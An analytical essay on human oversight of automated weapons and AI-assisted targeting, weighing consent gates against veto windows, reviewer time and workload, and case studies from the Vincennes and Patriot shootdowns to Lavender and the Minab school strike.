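A pause works best when the machine has somewhere safe to wait. The philosopher Kate Devitt, in a chapter also titled *Meaningful Human Command*, describes the Bluebottle, an Australian uncrewed boat that crosses the ocean by itself and switches to remote operation when it has to avoid a collision. A missile can't stop in mid-air while someone thinks, so the equivalent is to abort the attack, which is useful only if the missile can still turn away or destroy itself harmlessly. The law sometimes requires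 people to cancel an attack. Permission can also expire after a set number of attacks instead of a set time, as in the earlier example of a force that stops to check its results after 50 attacks.

### What the machine does without an answer

Operators may be silent because they are busy with another screen, are unsure what they are looking at, or have been killed. So the most important thing to know about an interruption point is what the machine does when it gets no answer.

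Suppose a machine recommends 100 targets, ten of them mistakes, and a reviewer catches every mistake among the targets they have time to check. If the reviewer checks all 100, a consent gate and a veto window produce the same result. If the reviewer checks only half, a consent gate still blocks every mistake, but the force misses 45 real targets. With a veto window, the force attacks those 45 but also attacks five of the mistakes.

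Whether it is worse to fire wrongly or to fail to fire depends on the target. A missile that nobody shoots down may sink a ship, but a lorry that nobody attacks today will often still be there tomorrow. It therefore makes sense to let a machine fire unless a human vetoes it in some kinds of defence, but to require human consent for most attacks on people and vehicles.

An enemy can also block the operator's answer by jamming the radio link. A weapon with a consent gate then can't fire, because it needs approval, but nobody can stop a weapon with a veto window. A commander who relies on the veto has to assume that it will fail when the fighting is heaviest. The consent gate has a different weakness. A tired operator can approve a strike without looking, and a rule to hold fire when no answer arrives doesn't prevent that.

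### Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

Air defences have combined these interruption points for decades. The Phalanx gun has the simplest arrangement, in which the operator can switch it to automatic. Some US ships also have the Ship Self-Defense System, which merges tracks from several sensors and ranks the threats. According to *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, from a training text for the sailors who maintain such weapons, this system can recommend an engagement to operators or, in automatic mode, fire the weapons, jam the missile's radar and launch decoys without first making a recommendation.

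The radar of Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). No crew could review that many one by one, so people on US warships make part of their decision beforehand by entering rules that the Navy calls doctrine. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for manuals on ship combat systems in general, describes doctrine as a way to adjust and select a system's automatic reactions. The specification also distinguishes manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation.

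For example, a rule might let the system fire without approval at anything that flies low, fast and straight towards the ship, but require approval for everything else. Humans would then have a veto window for one class of object and a consent gate for the rest, which is more precise than a single switch for the whole ship. Work adds that Aegis and Patriot can both return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby.

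The US Army's Patriot, which shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles, has separate settings for identification and engagement. Identification can be manual or automatic, and engagement can be semi-automatic or automatic. Hawley (2017), a military psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* that in semi-automatic mode the system will not fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. In either mode, the operator can abort the missile in flight. If identification is automatic and engagement is semi-automatic, the operator approves each shot, but the computer has already labelled the object.

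Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where there were few friendly aircraft to hit by mistake. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where many friendly aircraft fly. Hawley complains that its automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence its firing decisions. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use that mode. Attitudes changed after crews used it in 1991 against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage every step.

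In 2003, after a Patriot missile system had shot down a British aircraft, commanders improvised a way to require human consent before it fired. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Later an officer saw what looked like an incoming missile and ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the order allowed them to fire, and they shot down an American F-18.

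The Air Force then required its own specific authorisation for every Patriot shot, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile will often land before permission arrives. Requiring consent from someone further away made friendly pilots safer but left Patriot nearly useless to the people under the missiles.

### When a weapon cannot keep to its limits

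The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires testing and training that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing.

The Department of Defense's 2012 wording mentioned only time, so a munition that left its intended area could have complied if it kept to its time limit. The 2023 version adds a limit on place but has a weaker standard of assurance. Scharre (2023) notes that the 2012 measures had to "ensure" that weapons behaved as required, rather than just provide confidence that they would.

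Under this rule, a weapon that needs an answer and gets none must stop. That is the right default for an attack, but it helps only if the weapon can detect that it has left its limits, which is easier for a time limit than for a rule about whom to attack.

The rule also doesn't require anyone to watch the weapon while it stays within its limits. The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgement, in the American sense, covers how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and need not involve manual control. Work defends this with the example of a bomb that releases 40 small munitions over a group of armoured vehicles. Each munition picks its own target within seconds. Requiring a person to approve each strike would take 40 operators, and Work fears this would push commanders towards unguided bombs, which kill more bystanders.

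The arithmetic is a convincing argument against human intervention once the 40 munitions are falling, but not against requiring a person's consent just before release, when one person could check whether an ambulance had joined the column. Work would allow checkpoints of this kind, where a controller can stop, continue or change the plan, when they are "feasible and valuable", which leaves designers and commanders to decide whether to include them.

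### How much time a person has

Whether people can use an interruption point depends on how much time remains after the machine has done its own work. For an object that is coming towards its target, the sum is:

Time for a person = distance ÷ speed − (detection + display + the weapon's own action)

The figures in these examples are illustrative. A rocket fired from 6 kilometres away at an average of 400 metres a second arrives in 15 seconds. A ship has longer, but the curve of the earth hides low-flying missiles from its radar. A radar 20 metres above the water detects a missile flying at 5 metres only once it is about 27 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, just below the speed of sound, the missile takes 90 seconds to arrive, and at 900 metres a second it takes 30.

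| Target | Warning time | Detection | Display | Weapon's own action | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming rocket | 15 s | 3 s | 1 s | 8 s | 3 s |
| Fast sea-skimming missile | 30 s | 5 s | 2 s | 15 s | 8 s |
| Slower sea-skimming missile | 90 s | 5 s | 2 s | 15 s | 68 s |
| Parked missile launcher | 20 min | 2 min | 1 min | 5 min | 12 min |

A crew with three seconds to respond to a rocket can barely notice the alert, so the only useful human decision is whether to switch on the defence beforehand. Eight seconds may be enough to veto one shot at a fast missile, but four missiles at once would leave two seconds for each. A slower missile leaves more than a minute, in which a trained crew could check whether a friendly aircraft is in the way. Because the time available varies so much, the fact that a system is used for missile defence does not by itself justify automatic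 mode.

A parked vehicle has no speed, so the formula gives no deadline for attacking it. The 20 minutes in the table is a guess about how long the launcher's crew will stay, and a commander can often keep watching if the guess is wrong. When reviewers have only seconds for a target like this, it is because too many other targets are waiting or because someone has ordered that pace.

Faster software can give people more time to review a machine decision. If it cuts detection from five seconds to two, the commander can use the three seconds saved to fire sooner or to give the reviewer more time. Armies usually advertise faster firing, but the technology also allows longer review.

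Each reviewer's workload is the number of recommendations per hour divided by the number of reviewers. Suppose software sends 240 recommendations an hour to four people, so each gets one a minute. If a proper check takes five minutes, the four can complete only 48 an hour. The other 192 wait if each attack needs a reviewer's consent, but go ahead without a proper check if attacks proceed unless a reviewer vetoes them in time. To keep up, the unit needs 20 reviewers or software that sends fewer recommendations.

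The reported rate in the war against Iran was 1,000 targets a day, or about 42 an hour. If they arrived evenly, four reviewers would have nearly six minutes for each, which may be enough to confirm a tank in open desert. If checking a house takes an hour, the same rate requires 42 reviewers on duty at all times. An army that wants to attack this quickly and still review each target has to employ enough reviewers to keep up.

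### A minimum of five seconds

The law could protect time for human review by setting a minimum. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from 2026, proposes that at least five seconds pass between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Commanders could lengthen the delay, or waive it when operations demanded it. The delay would apply to attacks on people and on vehicles, ships or aircraft, but not to defences against incoming munitions, such as the Trophy system, which protects a tank by destroying a rocket-propelled grenade within milliseconds.

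Much of the evidence comes from studies of drivers who take back control of an automated car. Drivers with less than about three seconds could not build even a minimal awareness of their situation. With more time, their understanding improved meaningfully up to about seven seconds, and more slowly after that. The proposal bases its upper bound on research on identifying friend and foe in combat, where delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made identification markedly worse. Five seconds falls between the three-second minimum and this upper bound.

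These findings are a weak basis for the five-second figure. A driver who looks up sees a familiar kind of scene and has to work out whether something is in the way, while an operator may have to judge whether a boat is hostile, who else is aboard and whether the attack is lawful. The combat research concerned stale position data, but a pause needn't make the data stale, because the display can keep updating while the operator thinks. The driving and combat research therefore don't give the lower and upper limits of one range. If understanding improves until seven seconds, the driving studies also support seven seconds at least as well as five.

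In the proposal's opening example, a naval intelligence officer sees a boat closing on an aircraft carrier, with a confidence score of 94 per cent. She has time to read the score but not to find out what accounts for the other 6 per cent, or whether the radio signal the software matched to the boat came from it. Five seconds would still be too short to check. Americans for Responsible Innovation admits that a window of less than ten seconds was not enough for the Patriot operator in the 2003 Tornado shootdown, and claims only that a minimum time could make a remedy possible.

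Requiring a delay also leaves open whether the weapon may fire if nobody responds. If it waits five seconds and then fires unless somebody objects, people have only a short time to veto the shot, and the weapon would comply with the law even with nobody at the console. The proposal should have required a person's approval before firing. Even then, one reviewer spending five seconds on each target could approve 720 an hour.

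The exemptions limit where the rule is useful. It does not apply to incoming rockets and missiles, where time is shortest, and five seconds is far too little for a decision about a parked launcher. The rule would matter most for targets such as fast boats near a warship, and for reviewers who approve long lists with a click. Its advantage there is that investigators can check a delay in a computer log, whereas nobody can measure "appropriate" judgement. A five-second minimum would make sense as a guard against instant approval. But an army that treated five seconds as enough time for a decision would be worse off than one with no minimum, because its operators could cite the rule to justify rushed decisions.

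### Checkpoints before the final approval

A longer pause does not help much if software positions the forces and ranks the targets before a reviewer sees anything. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* adds that the number and variety of options can steer people's choices, often without their noticing.

Scherrenburg's *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, a paper from NATO's command-and-control centre, describes systems that act without human input once the status light for every component is green. This works for faults that the designers expected, but every light may still be green in a situation they did not anticipate. Scherrenburg also asks who chooses the filters that determine which data reach a commander.

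Annett and Giordano, whose scale of autonomy appeared earlier, propose a remedy called synthesized command, or SYNTHComm. In the 2025 version, published by INSS, people control the system at three stages. The system's architects write the basic logic, operational commanders set the mission's limits, and field supervisors watch it live and can override it. Software that gathers intelligence gets more freedom, but a person must evaluate and approve each target and each attack. When the system detects an anomaly, it must alert someone early enough for them to respond before harm occurs. Annett and Giordano accept that this takes time but think better judgement justifies the delay.

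*Synthesized Command & Control*, their 2026 version in Breaking Defense, relies much less on stopping to ask a human. It would build the commander's intent into the software as constraints and weights, using mathematics borrowed from sound. A stands for everything the system might do, spread over a range of frequencies. Low frequencies represent things that change slowly, such as the mission's purpose and policy limits, and high frequencies represent quick reactions to local events. A weighting W strengthens or weakens each part, as an equaliser adjusts bass and treble, and the result S is what the system does.

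Annett and Giordano are right that commanders should state their priorities before the machine ranks anything, but the mathematics is so far only an analogy, because they don't explain how to measure the frequency of a decision. The analogy also fits the problem badly in places. A low weight only makes a prohibited action less likely, when it has to be ruled out. Some of the most important reasons to stop also appear suddenly, such as a child running into the street, so a filter that damped quick reactions could damp a necessary one. If the 2026 version replaced live approval, it would be an elaborate set of limits chosen before launch, with the same weakness when facts change.

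A more practical course is to keep the 2025 version's approvals and add a few checkpoints where software narrows the options most. Someone could approve the list of target types and the confidence setting before a campaign begins. When the software cuts thousands of candidates to 20, a reviewer could look at a sample of those it rejected and some it nearly rejected. Another reviewer could check the plan before drones take up positions that make one attack much easier than the rest. Annett and Giordano are right that approval at every step would eliminate the speed that makes the software attractive, but these checks would happen hours or days before an attack, when there is time for them.

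### Instructions for a machine out of contact

Some machines will operate for days without a communication link to a human, and others will act too fast for a human to intervene even with a link. Devitt proposes that commanders write an "advance control directive" for these machines, modeled on the advance care directive used in medicine. Patients use advance care directives to record which treatments, such as tube feeding or resuscitation, they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves.

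A control directive would describe the machine, the conditions it can work in and the missions the commander authorises. It would also set out the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, and which records the machine must keep. The commander would prepare it by working through simulations with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. In these simulations, they would slow down fast systems, such as defences against cyberattacks, until people could follow each choice, and speed up slow ones, such as an underwater drone on a voyage of several weeks. Once out of contact, the machine would compare its surroundings with the scenarios in the directive and follow the approved actions. Devitt gives rescue robots in collapsed mines as an uncontroversial use, and argues that any justified autonomous weapon should have such a directive, but does not argue that any are justified.

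Devitt acknowledges considerable evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions and wishes change faster than their documents. Devitt replies that a machine can't change its mind and that engineers can restrict it to a few functions. That answers only part of the problem. A relative or doctor normally reads a patient's directive, and can see that it doesn't fit the case and interpret what the patient would have wanted, but no one can do this for a weapon that is out of contact.

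The most important line in a control directive would therefore be the instruction for situations that no scenario fits. As with the vehicle carrying the wounded soldier, the right instruction depends on the machine's job. A weapon should normally hold fire, but a rescue robot might do better to carry on. The directive should also have an expiry date, because facts can change, such as who lives in a valley.

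### When an interruption point is more than a formality

Hawley recalls that American air defences were long required to have "positive human control", but that nobody clearly defined the term and officials considered the requirement met with little more than a "warm body" at the console. A real human check needs four things. The first is enough time, as the calculations above show.

The reviewer also needs information from a source besides the machine. If a program mistakes a decoy for a launcher, a reviewer looking at the same photograph may well make the same mistake. Stanford FSI warns that oversight based on identical inputs may be illusory. A photograph from another angle would help more than a second reviewer looking at the same photograph. If no independent source is available, the reviewer should be able to answer that the evidence is insufficient, and that answer should count as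 a refusal.

The reviewer has to understand what the system can and can't recognise and what will happen after each possible answer, which is hard to learn in a hurry. The Department of Defense requires displays that show clearly which actions the operator must take, which the system will take, and what state the system is in. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to ready in 2003 needed this information.

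Last, the person must have the power to refuse. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* argues that a human somewhere in the chain is no safeguard unless authorised staff can reject an output without breaking the workflow. Under its proposal, the output could never trigger an attack by itself, and doubtful cases would go automatically to a higher level for review. Smaller arrangements matter too. If a yes takes one click and a no takes a written explanation to a colonel, the procedure is pushing people towards yes. An army could check for this by slipping known mistakes into the queue and counting how many its reviewers refuse. (How people perform in such tests is a question for the evidence on human oversight.)

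These requirements concern the person at the console. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a broader theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted an older account of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. They turned this into two conditions, tracking and tracing.

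Tracking requires the whole system, including the people in it, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of those who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. One way to test this is to change a single fact. If a school bus stops beside a launcher, and its presence is a reason not to fire, the attack should stop, whether because the weapon recognises buses or because someone watching the video calls it off.

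Tracing requires that someone involved in designing or using the system can understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects. A signature does not meet this requirement if the person who signed had no way of knowing what the weapon might do.

Neither condition requires that a person be able to interrupt the machine. A ship's gun in automatic mode over an empty sea may meet both if the captain understands the gun and the gun responds to the few facts that matter there. The Patriot crew in 2003 could abort a missile in flight, but the system did not respond to the fact that the aircraft was friendly, and the officer did not realise what the order would do. On this theory, an interruption point is valuable mainly when a person can respond to a reason that the machine can't. The same veto window may therefore be unnecessary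 at sea but inadequate over a town.

The theory is less helpful about how much tracking is enough, since no weapon or soldier responds to every relevant reason. It must also specify whose reasons count when the people involved have different ones. A drone cannot track everyone's reasons if, for example, its engineer set it to put civilian safety above almost everything else, while the commander accepts some risk to civilians and the government accepts more.

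If the investigators are right about the attack in Zaporizhzhia, tracing is fairly easy, because the operators chose a gas station in a city and could have known what an explosion there might do. Tracking is harder to judge, because it depends on whether we count the reasons the operators actually had or the ones they should have had. If they did not care who was nearby, a drone that ignored bystanders was tracking their actual reasons.

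## How well people challenge machines in practice

People who have the time, information and authority to stop a machine may still make the wrong decision. Some accept its mistakes without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias. Others show algorithm aversion, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Accident inquiries describe some well-documented failures and one famous success, but there is little evidence on how often crews decide correctly.

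### An airliner over the Strait of Hormuz

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis system tracked the airliner correctly. Its recordings show an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial air route and sending a civilian transponder code. But sailors in the control room reported an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. One of them had picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft still on the ground at the airport. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The ship's missiles killed all 290 people on board the airliner.

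Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's investigation, found that Aegis had worked as designed. He thought stress and an "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major part, because the crew expected an attack and interpreted what they saw to fit. They had reason to be afraid, since a year earlier an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark, which did not fire back. The equipment also made the mistake easier. The large screens did not show altitude, so someone had to read it from a smaller display and work out whether it was rising or falling.

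One officer called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. The captain acknowledged this, but the reports of a descending fighter kept coming. The commander of the nearby frigate Sides judged that the same aircraft was no threat.

When the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, its Aegis system had recorded the aircraft's altitude and transponder code correctly, but the crew had to work out for themselves that it was an airliner, and they misread the data. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats the shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis identified an airliner and the crew rejected the answer, but Aegis gave no such answer. A clearer display would probably have helped the crew more than greater trust in computers.

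### A false missile warning

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when Soviet satellites signaled a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov's job was to tell his superiors what was happening, and they would need most of the half hour before a missile could land. About five minutes after the first alarm, he reported that it was false.

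Petrov later told David Hoffman of the Washington Post that he had "a funny feeling in my gut". He also reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and he knew that the satellite system was new. Ground radars showed nothing, although they could not have detected missiles so early in their flight. Investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in his logbook.

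Petrov's most useful evidence was that five missiles were an odd way to start a nuclear war, which nothing in the satellite data showed. But this is one case, the account relies heavily on his own memory, and he is famous because he was right. He later said he had never been sure. An officer with the same gut feeling during a real attack would have been disastrously wrong. The episode shows that a person can overrule a machine's high-confidence warning under great pressure, but not how often people would do so correctly.

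### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot crews made the opposite mistake from the Vincennes crew by believing a machine that was wrong. On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed. The crew checked for a signal, received none and fired, killing both airmen.

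The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. That is much longer than the ten seconds or less that Americans for Responsible Innovation gives when discussing its five-second minimum. Waiting would probably have saved the airmen, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The crew were fully trained, but their training had focused on recognising standard threats rather than spotting false alarms. They also lacked other units' wider picture of the airspace, because much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

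A day or two later, an American F-16's instruments warned its pilot of a hostile radar. The pilot fired at it and hit a Patriot radar, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April, an officer ordered the launchers readied in response to an incoming missile that did not exist. The Patriots then shot down an F-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

A Defense Science Board task force that reviewed Patriot's performance reported in 2005 that the system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. In Iraq, however, they faced nine engagements with ballistic missiles amid about 41,000 coalition flights. If the system had mistaken just one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would have been wrong. Few operators would expect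 this of a system that classified 99.99 per cent of friendly flights correctly. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

*Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making* groups the Vincennes and Patriot accidents together as cases where people misconstrued information from automated systems. The grouping is fair, but it hides a practical problem, because an order to trust the instruments might have saved Flight 655 but would have done nothing for the Tornado. Both crews needed another way to identify the aircraft, since a general rule to trust machines more, or to trust them less, would not have solved either crew's problem.

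### Cadets and civilians

Experiments can show how often people accept bad advice, which accident reports cannot. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet looked at ten pictures of aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each, and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether the aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an answer, and the cadet could keep the first answer or switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested, and whether it was right.

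They compared the cadets with 702 young people who had attended university, taken from Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Horowitz and Kahn gave the same test in 2022 to 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The study found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little experience tended to trust it too much, and those with more were better at judging when to rely on it.

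| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, headline rate | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as the study counts it | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Switched after advice from a well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched after advice from an adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

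The headline rates of automation bias include rounds in which the AI was right and so could not mislead anyone. The estimated rates are about twice as high for rounds in which it was wrong. By either measure, the cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public.

It is less clear that their training explains the difference. The public group got only 52 per cent of the practice pictures right, when guessing would have produced about 50 per cent, and people who are guessing have little reason to defend their answers. The gap remained when Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores, but five pictures are a crude measure of skill. The public group also took the test before ChatGPT came out. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference.

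More encouragingly, the cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested, while the amount of testing made little difference to the public. A good reviewer should take testing into account as the cadets did, provided the claims about it are true.

The result for algorithm aversion is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 229 of 516 rounds, and conclude that military training had made them no more willing than the public to accept good advice. But 236 cadets each completed five easy rounds, and an AI gave advice in four-ninths of these, or about 524. The 516 rounds therefore seem to include nearly all the easy rounds with AI advice, even those where the AI merely confirmed the cadet's answer. Since the advice was correct about half the time, 229 rejections would mean that cadets turned down almost nine in ten correct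 recommendations. More likely, many of them had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often cadets distrust correct AI advice.

In two other experiments, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, people decided whether to attack simulated targets and then received random advice from a robot. Changing their minds in response made them about 20 per cent less accurate. They were less willing to reverse a decision that someone was a civilian ally than a decision that someone was an enemy. This suggests that bad advice may be less likely to persuade people to kill than to persuade them not to.

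*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested people searching for underwater threats with software that pointed out possible targets. They used the software sensibly, but it did not help them find or classify threats better at the times of day when they were most alert. Tired people also became more confident in their false alarms. A tired reviewer's confidence in a target may therefore deserve less trust than a rested reviewer's doubts.

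### Why crews may behave differently

Military crews work with the same system for months and learn how it behaves, including when it tends to fail, whereas volunteers in a short experiment use an unfamiliar machine for a few minutes. Crews also work in teams, take orders and know that a mistake may kill someone. These differences could make them more careful than volunteers, but could also make them more reluctant to question a machine that their commander trusts.

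The advice in the West Point experiment was also wrong about half the time, whereas a weapon that passes its tests should be wrong much less often. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 500 correct alerts in a row is likely to check the next one less carefully. Laboratory studies in which the machine is often wrong may therefore overstate how alert people would be on a long watch.

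Experience does not reliably prevent automation bias. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed decades of research in 2010 and found it in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that training or instructions could not prevent it. The West Point results cannot refute this conclusion, because cadets are still students and the test involved no danger, colleagues or long periods without errors. Kahn and colleagues themselves call for tests on sergeants, more senior officers and other services.

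Other surveys of military personnel measure attitudes rather than decisions. Kahn and colleagues cite research by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, which found that some military groups trusted AI in principle but were conservative about how armies should use and supervise it. People with a queue of targets in front of them may not do what they approved of in a survey.

### Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army was relying on software called Lavender to choose people to kill in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army used it despite knowing that about 10 per cent of its identifications were wrong. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that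 it was a man.

If these figures are right, one person could have checked the whole list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If 10 per cent of the names were wrong, 3,700 people would have been listed by mistake. Confirming that a target is a man would catch very few of these errors, because most wrongly listed people are also men. A longer check would help only if it examined whether the man was a fighter.

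The army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said its analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. On that account, Lavender's output reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

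Both sides agree that Lavender exists and that analysts used it in targeting. The size of the list, its error rate and the 20-second checks are still allegations, though they come from people who say they took part. The Washington Post's account doesn't fully rule out hurried checks. A commander who accepts a lower level of confidence adds names to the list, which leaves less time to check each one unless the army also adds reviewers. Records of how long analysts spent on each name would settle much of this, but the army has not published any.

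### Maven and the school in Minab

The American company Palantir makes the Maven Smart System for the US military. The system combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, suggests targets, and helps staff match weapons to them. It also uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that senior US officials acknowledged relying on Maven to identify the most important targets. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven helped the United States strike ten times as many targets in the first 24 hours as had been possible before.

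That speed also reduces the number of people involved. Before the war, a US Army corps using Maven matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. A smaller staff has fewer people who might happen to notice a mistake, though most of the 2,000 were presumably not there to look for them.

On the first morning of the war, 28 February 2026, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, has identified 157 people who died, 123 of them children. A UN fact-finding mission reached the same figures and concluded that two American cruise missiles hit the school, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media gave higher death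 tolls. President Trump said he did not think the United States was responsible, but the head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

The school stood inside the walled compound of a Revolutionary Guard base, but a fence had separated it from the base for more than ten years. A US official told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the attack (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, 2026). The people who prepared the targets did not know this. Futurism relays a preliminary finding, first reported by the New York Times, that Central Command officers had produced the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

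Early accounts of the deadly strike on a school in Iran blamed people rather than software. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former officers and people familiar with the campaign who thought that human analysts had missed both changes in satellite images and public information about the school. The compound had probably been on a list of possible targets long before the war. Reviewers would normally have checked it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack. They could have asked for software to compare old and new images, but Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had.

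In October, Bloomberg reported a larger role for Maven, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes's summary of that report, military records still labelled the school as a Guard facility, and Maven listed it among its recommended targets. Some Central Command staff had trusted such recommendations too much, and specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site. Bloomberg did not suggest that the software had ordered or carried out the attack.

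These accounts conflict less than the argument over whether to blame AI suggests. People left a wrong label in the database, software turned the label into a recommendation, and other people approved it. If a reviewer checked the recommendation against the same database, the two would have agreed. Albergotti notes that even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Minab therefore looks more like a failure to consult other sources than a failure to overrule a machine.

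Nobody has established publicly how long anyone spent reviewing the school, what they saw on their screens, or whether someone raised a doubt. The Independent's *Concerns raised over US military ‘using AI’ in Iran war* (2026) reports that Cooper has said people make the final targeting decisions. The Pentagon told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. David Petraeus, a retired general, also believes that a person made the final decision at Minab. All three statements may be true, but none shows that the person examined the evidence.

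The investigation could answer some of these questions. Egypt Independent reports that Central Command received the findings in April, and that an official attributed the delay since then to the need to examine failures going back years. In July, members of Congress pressed the Pentagon to release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By late October the Pentagon had not published the report or announced a release date.

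We also can't tell from Minab whether AI has made American targeting more or less accurate, because the Pentagon has not published how many of its thousands of attacks hit the wrong target. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven was about 60 per cent accurate and human analysts 84 per cent. Those figures are old for this kind of software, and a better image classifier might not have corrected a wrong entry in the database. The Independent and Airwars separately identified Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi as the first known civilian to die in a US airstrike that officials acknowledged was AI-assisted. His death does not by itself show that the AI made an error or that a reviewer missed one.

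### What helps reviewers

The evidence is strongest that independent information helps people challenge machines. The commander of another ship, the Sides, recognised that Flight 655 was no threat, and Petrov drew on what he knew about nuclear strategy. The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked the wider air picture, and the staff who targeted the school apparently never searched for it online. All of this is hindsight, since nobody counts the times a second source misled a crew. But the pattern is hard to dismiss because the cases differ so much in technology and circumstances.

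Central Command seems to have drawn the same lesson. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), citing Bloomberg, describes dozens of changes to Maven after Minab. Maven can now flag inconsistent intelligence and help analysts determine whether a building is in civilian use, but it still cannot correct the official databases itself. The military has also added more public information to its targeting process. These changes are sensible, but no published results show whether they work. They could backfire if analysts take the absence of a warning as proof that a target is sound.

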